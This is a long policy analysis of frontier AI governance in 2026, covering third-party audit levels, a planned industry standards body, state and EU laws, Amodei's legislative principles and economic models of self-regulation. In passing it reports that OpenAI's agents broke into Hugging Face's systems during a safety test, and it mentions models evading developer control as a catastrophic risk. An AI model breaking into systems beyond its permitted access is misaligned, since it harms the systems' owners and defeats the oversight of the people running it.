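In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have a federal center license verification organizations and require large developers to hire one twice a year. These auditors would assess both whether a company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. The center would receive the results, refer cases to the attorney general and revoke the licenses of bad auditors. The bill is closer than any other to Hadfield and Clark's design, but it was still a discussion draft in July.

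### How much an audit can establish

Two companies could both advertise that they had passed an independent audit, even if one auditor spent three weeks testing a single model and the other spent a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish such audits. Miles Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent auditing.

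| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to several versions of a model | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; internal documents, staff interviews, partial access to model internals | Sloppy practices; cherry-picked test results | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
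| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small training runs | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

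Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027, but only with heavy investment. Cost should not be the main obstacle, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the Illinois law begins to apply. Trust is a bigger problem, because for now the leading companies would have audits that can expose carelessness but would probably miss a determined fraud.

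The higher levels examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can miss risks elsewhere. A company may have a well-guarded public chatbot and a riskier internal model with wider permissions. It may also change a filter or add a tool the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they change. Auditors would need far more access than most have had. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators employee-like access.

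Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to oversee the private firms. It would inspect audits, withdraw accreditation from bad auditors, and set standards subject to final government approval. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

### Who would write the standard

Auditors need a standard to audit against. Illinois tells its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis considers this the main gap. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he points to California's new registry and asks what standard the auditors will inspect against.

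Gadinis proposes that an independent board turn AI companies' existing safety practices into a written standard, and that auditors verify that each lab meets it. The companies already have safety frameworks, review committees and outside testers. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But the companies lack an independent check that they follow these procedures. Gadinis does not want a federal agency to write the standard, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the agency's head would answer to the president.

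The precedent is international accounting. The profession set up its own standards committee in 1973. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules until the committee changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards it sets. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

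This shows that a private standard-setter can become more independent of its industry, although it took more than 25 years and pressure from a strong regulator. But standards and auditors may not be enough. American companies had both when Enron collapsed, and Congress responded by adding an oversight board under the SEC, whose leaders now have less protection from the president.

Hadfield and Clark are more skeptical of private standard-setters. They cite research finding that industry groups supplied 60 to 65 percent of the responses to the American accounting standards board's proposals. They also argue that some questions, such as what counts as discrimination, are matters of public values that engineers should not settle by consensus. How much catastrophic risk to accept is surely such a question. Gadinis's board could write good rules for documenting tests and reporting failures, but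 it would have a weaker claim to decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

### The danger of lenient auditors

If companies choose and pay their auditors, an auditor that is easy to satisfy may win more business. Hadfield and Clark reply that licensed regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because a regulator that failed to achieve the required outcomes would lose its license. This is a good answer for car accidents, because a lenient regulator's clients would soon have noticeably more of them. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes, since a careless auditor and a careful one could both go years without a disaster.

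The small number of clients makes this worse. Brundage and colleagues write that auditors in other professions commonly treat a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of their income as a threat to their independence. Suppose a dozen frontier developers pay equal fees and their auditors have no other income. A single auditor serving all of them would get about 8 percent of its income from each. If two auditors split the clients evenly, each client would provide about 17 percent of its auditor's income, and with three auditors, 25 percent. Competition would make it easier to replace a bad auditor but would also make each auditor more afraid of losing a client. Auditors could reduce this dependence by taking on other work, as long as they did not sell consulting to the companies they audit.

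The auditors would also need staff who understand frontier models, and many people who do have worked for the developers or own shares in them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making staff sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off the auditors' boards and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background. Brundage and colleagues would be more flexible, because strict rules could leave too few qualified people. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but let other specialists take part if they disclosed their holdings.

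Changing who pays would address the incentive more directly, and economists have tested this in field experiments in other industries. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, and their level 3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding. Illinois bans paying for a particular result, but an auditor can still expect a favorable report to help it keep the client. A developer that dislikes its auditor's report can hire a different auditor the next year, and the law's audit provisions do not require it to explain why.

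## The case for an industry body that starts without government

The supervised SRO that Thomas wants would need an act of Congress, and Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. Some in the industry think the leading companies should build a standards body now by private agreement, with legislation to follow. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning one under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

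### How the companies came to plan it alone

The three companies first wanted federal oversight, and for a while they seemed likely to get it. In July, Nguyen and colleagues thought the industry and the administration could soon agree on something like FINRA. Hess reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* (2026) that officials had circulated a draft executive order about a public-private organization to supervise model releases.

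The draft order had stalled by late August. Some sources blame Zuckerberg and Huang, whereas *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order lacked support inside the administration. Both could be true, since Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump about the proposed regulator (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*), and the call could have reduced support for the order. As that title indicates, industry would have run the body under either option. When the order stalled, the companies lost a public supervisor but could still build the rest.

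Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that senior officials met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails. But the president was calling fears about AI a "hoax", and the White House wanted the three companies to agree first. If the companies had also waited for the government, there might have been no common standard.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

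On September 15, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, told a Washington briefing that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI traced the idea for a standards body to Hassabis's proposal for one like FINRA. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

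Almost all the more specific details come from unnamed sources, mainly through a story that The Information published on September 24 and other outlets summarized. One summary, *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, adds that SAFA's standards would be voluntary.

| Subject | OpenAI has confirmed | Unnamed sources say | Open in late September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Joint work with Anthropic and Google | The three plan to set up SAFA | Who else could join, and how |
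| Model | A body like FINRA | Like FINRA, but without government oversight | How to divide the work with existing public bodies |
| Launch | No date | End of 2026 or early 2027 | Who would lead it |
| Testing | No details | SAFA would support outside tests before release | Whether SAFA would also run tests |
| Enforcement | No details | Voluntary standards | What would happen to a company that broke them |

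No launch, charter, confirmed appointment or withdrawal has been reported since late September, but the target date has not yet passed.

Candidates the working group has discussed for chief executive and chair include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Possible science advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had not yet approached some of these people. The list suggests that the companies want both political parties and the safety research community to take SAFA seriously. It also shows how hard it is to find experts without ties to the industry, since Christiano would be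 helping to set standards for OpenAI.

### What SAFA would do

SAFA would reportedly have four main tasks. It would support third-party testing before a model's release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors.

The work on voluntary commitments may be the most useful. A common standard could replace a dozen different frameworks and specify which tests a developer must run, how long outsiders get to attack the safeguards, and which results require the developer to delay a model's release. An auditor could then compare two companies directly.

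SAFA would fill another gap by certifying auditors, since Illinois does not license them. A developer could choose a certified firm to show that it had not simply picked the most agreeable one. SAFA would then resemble the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose, except that the audited companies would have founded it.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubt that it has the resources to keep up and want further tests. A testing body needs access to unreleased models and far more staff and computing power than one that only writes standards. If SAFA only certified other testers, it could start sooner, but it would know less about whether its own standards worked.

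SAFA would also decide which models count as frontier models. Thomas would leave this decision to the public supervisor, which SAFA would not have. The planners don't expect SAFA to cover Meta or most developers of open models at first, but it could include them once their models reached the threshold. The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere has already accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

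### Why build first

Timing is probably the supporters' best argument. If SAFA opened in early 2027, it would have most of a year to test its standards before Illinois developers need auditors and before California must publish its criteria for verification organizations. Congress looked unlikely to act sooner. Claims Journal reported in September that any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing by the end of the year, and that lawmakers were expected to spend the short session after the November elections on the Pentagon's budget.

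*Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article from George Washington University, argues that the delay has deeper causes than a busy Congress. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, American courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. With limited exceptions, they no longer have to. Companies can also challenge a rule when it first harms them, and can demand stronger procedural protections when an agency tries to punish them. A federal rule on frontier AI could therefore spend years in court, and the next administration might drop it. The article predicts that industry self-regulation will become a main form of American AI governance in the near term.

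Private rulebooks have an advantage here, because a company that has agreed to one presumably has fewer grounds to sue over it. But the argument is mostly about federal agencies, and California and Illinois have already passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers. The article treats the growing number of state rules as a patchwork that makes compliance less predictable, but some of those rules bind companies now.

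Another argument is that the companies know things that no legislator does, and would know more if they shared what they know. Each lab sees its own failures in detail but learns about its rivals' failures mostly through the news. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test, a full technical account would have helped other labs check whether their own agents might do the same. A common reporting format would make such accounts routine and let researchers compare them.

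Lehane cited the airlines as a precedent for competitors helping one another on safety. Airlines share safety data, but American carriers do so under the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies and can ground them. The precedent shows that rivals can cooperate on safety without losing their competitive edge, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so without a regulator. A voluntary reporting scheme can also discourage companies from looking for incidents and reporting them, because the company that does so most thoroughly may appear to be the most dangerous.

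Supporters also expect a private standard to make later legislation easier. Legislators who adopt a standard that companies have used for a year can see what it costs and where companies found loopholes. *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes how the federal government could strengthen such a standard in steps. Agencies could first tie their purchases to it, and Congress could later write it into law.

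Illinois offers a shorter route. If SAFA's criteria came to count as the "generally accepted auditing standards" that the state's law calls for, auditors there might well apply them without any further vote. A private standard would then have some legal force, as supporters hope. But the same would be true of a lenient standard, and the first standard in a field is hard to replace once auditors have built their business around it.

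The article's last step, writing the private standard into federal law, carries a similar risk. The article suggests that this could support overriding state rules that conflict or go too far. If Congress also added a supervisor and penalties, the public might be better off than under a mixture of state laws. But if it adopted only SAFA's voluntary standards and overrode the Illinois audits, frontier developers would have fewer obligations than if SAFA had never existed.

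### How strict a voluntary standard can be

Suppose that three companies each give outside testers one week with a new model because none wants to fall behind. If its rivals did the same, company A would accept eight weeks, company B four and company C two. The longest period all three would support is two weeks. This is far less than A would accept, but it doubles testing at every company without putting any of them behind. Supporters of an early start are right that even a modest agreement can be worth having.

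A majority vote would set the standard at four weeks, but C could then leave and go back to one week. A and B would then face the same pressure as before, and the standard might collapse. A voluntary body therefore has trouble setting a standard much stricter than its least willing important member wants. Compulsory membership would remove this limit, and it is the main thing the companies gave up by going ahead without the government.

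The limit is even tighter if a serious competitor never joins. SAFA's members would have to slow down for tests, while a company like Meta could release a comparable model without those tests. This might matter little while the three founders are well ahead. If an outsider caught up, the founders would have a reason to weaken the standard at about the time more companies needed to follow it.

### The body that already exists

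Frontier developers have had a joint safety organization since July 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. They wanted it to advance safety research, technical evaluations and benchmarks, and to build a public library of solutions, according to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit. Its current mandates are to identify best practices and help develop standards, to advance research, and to help share information.

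This overlaps a good deal with the plans for SAFA, and three of the forum's four founders back both. But only SAFA would set the standards, decide which models they cover and certify the people who check them. 李 says the aim is a body with more power to act, which might take part directly in testing.

The forum's history gives some support to both sides. Fierce competitors have kept a joint organization going for more than three years without a law. But two and a half years after the forum's launch, Brundage and colleagues still found no accepted, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. The forum is only partly to blame, since its founders asked it to support standards rather than impose them. Still, anyone who expects SAFA to produce strict rules within months has to explain why the same companies would now agree on what they left open for so long. One plausible explanation is that the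 models have become much more dangerous and the companies are now frightened.

In the report that 李 summarizes, a person who had worked with the forum doubted that such an organization would solve the problem. The person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution.

### Whether it is only a first stage

SAFA is modeled on FINRA, but without a public supervisor it would be self-regulation in the strict sense. It could presumably withdraw a certificate or expel a member, but the company could stay in business, unlike most brokers expelled from FINRA. Stan notes that Bill Gates had said a week earlier that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

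The reply is that SAFA would only begin this way. The three companies asked for federal oversight first, and OpenAI says it still wants legislation. Lehane told reporters that OpenAI supports the Obernolte–Trahan framework, is open to a separate Senate proposal on catastrophic risks, and would back "whatever we can get through". At the UN Security Council on September 23, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for national and international standards. Campaigning so publicly for laws would be odd if SAFA were secretly meant to prevent them.

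But even if the companies were sincere in September, they may not support a particular bill later. Once SAFA is running, a company that dislikes the bill can point to it as proof that the industry already has oversight, and a legislator who would rather avoid the issue can agree. Constantin observes that each binding review recently proposed in Washington has been turned into a voluntary one. The published accounts of SAFA do not mention a date or an event that would bring in a supervisor, whereas Hassabis's plan at least had a mandatory second phase.

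Only the government can supply a public supervisor, but the companies could make the reply more convincing on their own. They could agree by contract to penalties, such as letting SAFA publish every failed audit, or having each member deposit a large sum that it would lose if it broke the standard or left without long notice. Such a deposit would also make it harder for the least willing member to threaten to leave. The charter could commit SAFA to apply for federal supervision as soon as a law allowed it, and give outsiders a majority on the board until then.

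## The case for direct public rules

Deposits and contracts could make a private body stricter, but the companies would still decide how much danger everyone else has to accept. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), Graham Steele, a senior fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, wants public oversight to take the lead. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) highlights his line that self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" but not a substitute for it.

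Steele and Thomas are closer than they may sound, since Thomas also wants a public agency that can impose its own rules. They differ mainly on who acts first. Thomas would have the industry body write the rules and examine the companies, whereas direct regulation gives both jobs to the agency, which might ask a private body for help with matters such as test methods.

### Who carries the risk

Suppose releasing a model now instead of next month would earn its developer $2 billion but carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the public would want the developer to wait. But a developer worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion and it gains by releasing the model.

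An agreement among rivals would make waiting cheaper, because no company would lose customers to another. But if a joint delay still cost each company $1 billion, each would have a financial reason to vote against it. An industry body can therefore stop its members from racing one another and still accept far more risk than the public would. The example leaves out that AI executives would suffer in a catastrophe too, and many of them seem frightened. That fear should make them more careful than their financial incentives alone would, but it is a weak basis for a regulatory system.

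Members may also be unwilling to punish one another when the stakes are highest. They could easily censure a company for a late report, but ordering it to abandon a training run that cost billions would invite a lawsuit, and the members who voted for the order would know that their own runs could be next. Thomas partly concedes this by leaving large fines and the suspension of released models mostly to the public supervisor.

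Government also has a better claim to make these decisions, because it answers to voters and courts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies political communication at George Washington University, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But Karpf points out that Amodei's company is winning that race, and objects to giving its chief executive so much power even if his concern is genuine. In *Fear Itself*, Elizabeth Wilkins (2026), who runs the Roosevelt Institute, adds that companies can use "safety" to protect themselves from competitors, and that talk of extinction can draw attention away from more immediate harms. Wilkins wants workers and civil society to help make the rules.

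Public accountability does not guarantee strict rules, though. An agency that answers to a president who calls fears about AI a hoax may do very little, and voters can correct that only at the next election. Courts can act sooner, but mostly to stop an agency from doing too much.

### What California and New York require

Two state laws already turn the companies' safety frameworks into legal duties. The laws' main requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

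| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

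California's law shortens the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees from retaliation if they report such dangers.

These laws fill a gap, because nobody could fine a company for breaking the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024. But each company still writes its own framework, and neither law lets the state block a model for being too dangerous. The threat of a fine also gives a company a reason to promise less. Anthropic loosened its policy the month after SB 53 took effect, though it blamed competition, not the law.

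The fines are also small. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The laws probably work better for getting information than for deterrence. Anthropic, which supported both, seems to see them that way. The Decoder describes them as transparency laws and reports that Amodei no longer considers transparency enough. He wants something more like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with technical inspections before a model ships.

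### Binding duties and a voluntary code in Europe

The European Union's AI Act gives the public authority much more power. Since August 2025 it has required companies that supply general-purpose AI models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Companies with the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California.

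The Act gives little detail on how to do all this. Much of that detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with input from about a thousand companies, researchers and other groups. The Commission and a board of member-state representatives then judged it adequate.

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to companies with systemic-risk models. A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and give the authorities a report on each model, normally before release. It must bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. It must report a serious disruption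 of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within ten days.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must obey the Act either way. A company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while a company that doesn't sign must show this in some other way. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but the Act still applies to Meta. A company that stays out of SAFA would have no such legal duties, so Europe can set a stricter code than a purely voluntary body can.

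The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the supervisor. The AI Code has no equivalent of the accredited monitor that the GDPR requires for a private-sector code. Outside evaluators supply evidence, and the AI Office judges whether the company has done enough. The evaluators' role is probably close to the narrow one that Steele would give private bodies.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, the most important change that year. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Models that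 were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

One early case suggests that the duties matter. OpenAI reported the July break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office as well as disclosing it publicly, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which adds that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such events. The Commission could not yet fine anyone in July, so fear of an immediate penalty does not explain the report. But this is a single case, and because OpenAI also chose to tell the public, it is weak evidence of whether a company would report something it could keep secret. It is also unclear how well the Act covers accidents during internal tests, since its duties mostly concern models that a company puts on the market.

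Two other limits are clearer. Companies that sign the Code still draft their own frameworks, so the AI Office has to judge a different text from each of them. The Commission can keep an American model out of Europe, but it has little direct power over training in California.

### Amodei's proposal for American law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes five principles for US legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would have to test each model. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could then block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

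Evaluators with roughly an employee's access would work inside each company. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, compares them to bank supervisors. Capability thresholds would hold back any model whose safety and security had not kept up with its abilities. Under a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to build the next one.

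Anthropic has adopted a much shorter waiting period than its chief executive, Amodei, recommends, and that gap is a strong argument for a law. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will wait only 14 when acting alone. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Voluntary action can therefore be expensive and useful, but Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei also says that "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public.

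Anthropic's lobbying also shows why critics do not want companies to write the law. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving officials the power to stop or discourage a model's release if it posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Quartz (2026) reported that fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. By October, Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill that set a much higher bar for intervention. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the leaked text. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

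The word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft bill might exclude a model that makes a biological attack much more likely over the next three years, even though the law should prevent exactly that kind of danger. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and prefers Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said after the backlash that it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Amodei's November wording, "unacceptable risk", is much broader, but it leaves the hardest judgment to whoever applies the law.

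Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the chances of a federal law. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any such law, and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override the veto was unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate.

### Whether government could keep up

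Even a good law would need competent people to enforce it. The law professor Kevin Frazier writes that existing government systems cannot properly detect the risks or judge the labs' safeguards (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, the gap between regulators and industry is even wider in AI than in finance, where regulators at least know what kinds of risk to look for. William Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, argues in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (2026) that the government that runs the post office is poorly suited to regulating complicated markets, and he favors an SRO. He also suspects that the leading AI companies support direct regulation because it would protect them from new competitors.

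The public supervisor in Thomas's plan would also face the shortage of experts, but INSEAD Knowledge itself concludes that self-regulation is necessary but insufficient. Public supervision may also take less work than it seems. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, counts roughly five frontier labs and thinks that government could assess them faster than a new industry of private assessors could. With so few companies, government could place a team at each one if Congress funded it.

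Speed is a separate problem. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) says that frontier AI "moves on a different clock" from federal rulemaking. Europe addresses this by putting lasting duties in the law and the details in a code that is easier to revise. Government can also act quickly, as it did in June when export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5. But Lawfare reports that informal negotiations, not a settled procedure, ended those restrictions. To prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions, Amodei wants a defined administrative process, which would be fairer but take longer.

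Under the proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency hadn't finished its tests by the deadline. An understaffed agency would then let dangerous models through. If developers had to wait for the result, a staff shortage would delay releases instead, and the companies would have a strong reason to lobby for a bigger agency budget. But slow officials could hold back harmless and useful models for months.

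The FAA, Amodei's own example, shows the danger of a public regulator relying too heavily on the company it regulates. It delegated much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress then tightened the FAA's control over delegated certification.

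## Whether codes work without penalties and a regulator behind them

The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX, but it depended on Boeing's employees for much of what it knew about the plane. Industry codes tend to have the opposite weakness, because their members understand the technology but can do little to punish one another. Whether a code still works depends largely on what a firm expects to happen if it breaks a promise.

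### A firm's choice in numbers

A firm that cares only about money will keep a commitment if doing so costs less than the expected penalty for breaking it. The expected penalty is the chance that someone detects the breach, times the chance that someone then acts on it, times the size of the penalty. In a voluntary code, the penalty cannot exceed what the firm would lose by leaving the code, because the firm would leave rather than accept a larger one.

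Suppose keeping a commitment costs a firm $10 million a year, and membership in the code is worth $30 million a year to the firm, mostly through customers who insist on membership.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Chance of action | Penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms check themselves | 10% | 20% | $30 million | $0.6 million |
| Add an outside monitor | 60% | 20% | $30 million | $3.6 million |
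| Also make expulsion nearly automatic | 60% | 90% | $30 million | $16.2 million |
| Also add a public fine | 60% | 90% | $200 million | $108 million |

The monitor raises the chance of detection from 10 to 60 percent, but the firm still breaks its promise because it doubts that anyone will act. It complies once expulsion is nearly automatic. But if the commitment cost $50 million instead of $10 million, even certain expulsion would not be enough, and the public fine would be necessary too. The monitor would still be necessary, because with a 10 percent chance of detection the expected fine would be $18 million, less than the cost of complying.

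The most important AI commitments are expensive to keep. If releasing a model a month early is worth $2 billion to its developer, and the chances of detection and action are as good as in the last row, the penalty would have to exceed $3.7 billion to deter the early release. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined at most $300 million for breaking the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can also take a model off the European market, which could cost the developer much more and so is probably the stronger deterrent.

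### Why an industry body investigates too little

The table treats the chances of detection and action as fixed, but the members of an SRO can influence both. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models how an SRO that serves its members would use this influence. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) gives a numerical version.

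In one model of a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a customer hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment that will return either 200 or 20. The customer cannot see the result, so the agent could report 20 and keep the other 180. The customer can rely on the SRO to investigate low reports and fine liars, or can offer the agent a bonus for reporting a high return. If the SRO rarely investigates, the bonus must be large to make honesty worthwhile. The agents are the SRO's members and they collect the bonuses, so the SRO chooses to investigate rarely. Nobody cheats in this model, but lax enforcement still hurts customers because they have to pay larger bonuses.

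With Van Koten and Ortmann's main set of numbers, a self-regulatory organization (SRO) left alone would investigate 32 percent of low reports, giving its members a payoff of 17 and customers a payoff of 7. A government acting alone would investigate 67 percent, even though each investigation costs it four times as much as it costs the SRO.

Now suppose the government can add its own investigations after seeing how much the SRO investigates. If the SRO still investigates 32 percent, the government steps in, customers pay for its expensive investigations, some take their business elsewhere, and the members' payoff falls to 10. If the SRO investigates 67 percent itself, the government adds nothing and the members get 11. The SRO therefore investigates just enough to keep the government out, and the customers' payoff rises to 13.

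This supports Thomas's argument for a supervised SRO, but it also means the SRO is only as strict as the government would have been. When Van Koten and Ortmann made government investigations still more expensive, the government's preferred rate fell from 67 to 54 percent, so an SRO would have to do less to keep the government from stepping in. If the government would never act, the SRO would go back to 32 percent. A weak AI supervisor would therefore be a problem even if the SRO had excellent staff and did nearly all the work.

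Van Koten and Ortmann tested the prediction on 168 people in Prague, who played in pairs for money, one as the self-regulatory organization (SRO) and the other as the government. In the last few of the ten rounds, 50 to 60 percent of pairs made the predicted choices, compared with the 11 percent expected from random play. But the participants saw the payoffs in a table, so the experiment shows that people can learn this strategy but doesn't show that real SROs follow it.

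The model may also be too optimistic about self-regulation by AI companies. In the model, the self-regulatory organization can't be too lax, because customers with better options would leave. But a catastrophe could also harm people who aren't customers of any AI company, and they can't exert that pressure by leaving.

### Responsible Care before outside checks

In 1989 the American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a code with almost no penalties, and required all its members to adopt it. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990.

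The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes prescribed practices without setting performance targets. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a firm could arguably comply by making a trivial reduction. AI safety frameworks have a similar weakness, since each company chooses its own thresholds. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment. A board member of the industry association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

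There were reasons to think a code might work without penalties. Executives might be ashamed to report poor results to their peers, managers might come to care more about the environment, and firms might learn from one another how to cut pollution cheaply. The calculation above includes none of these motives. But a firm might also join for the reputation and then do very little.

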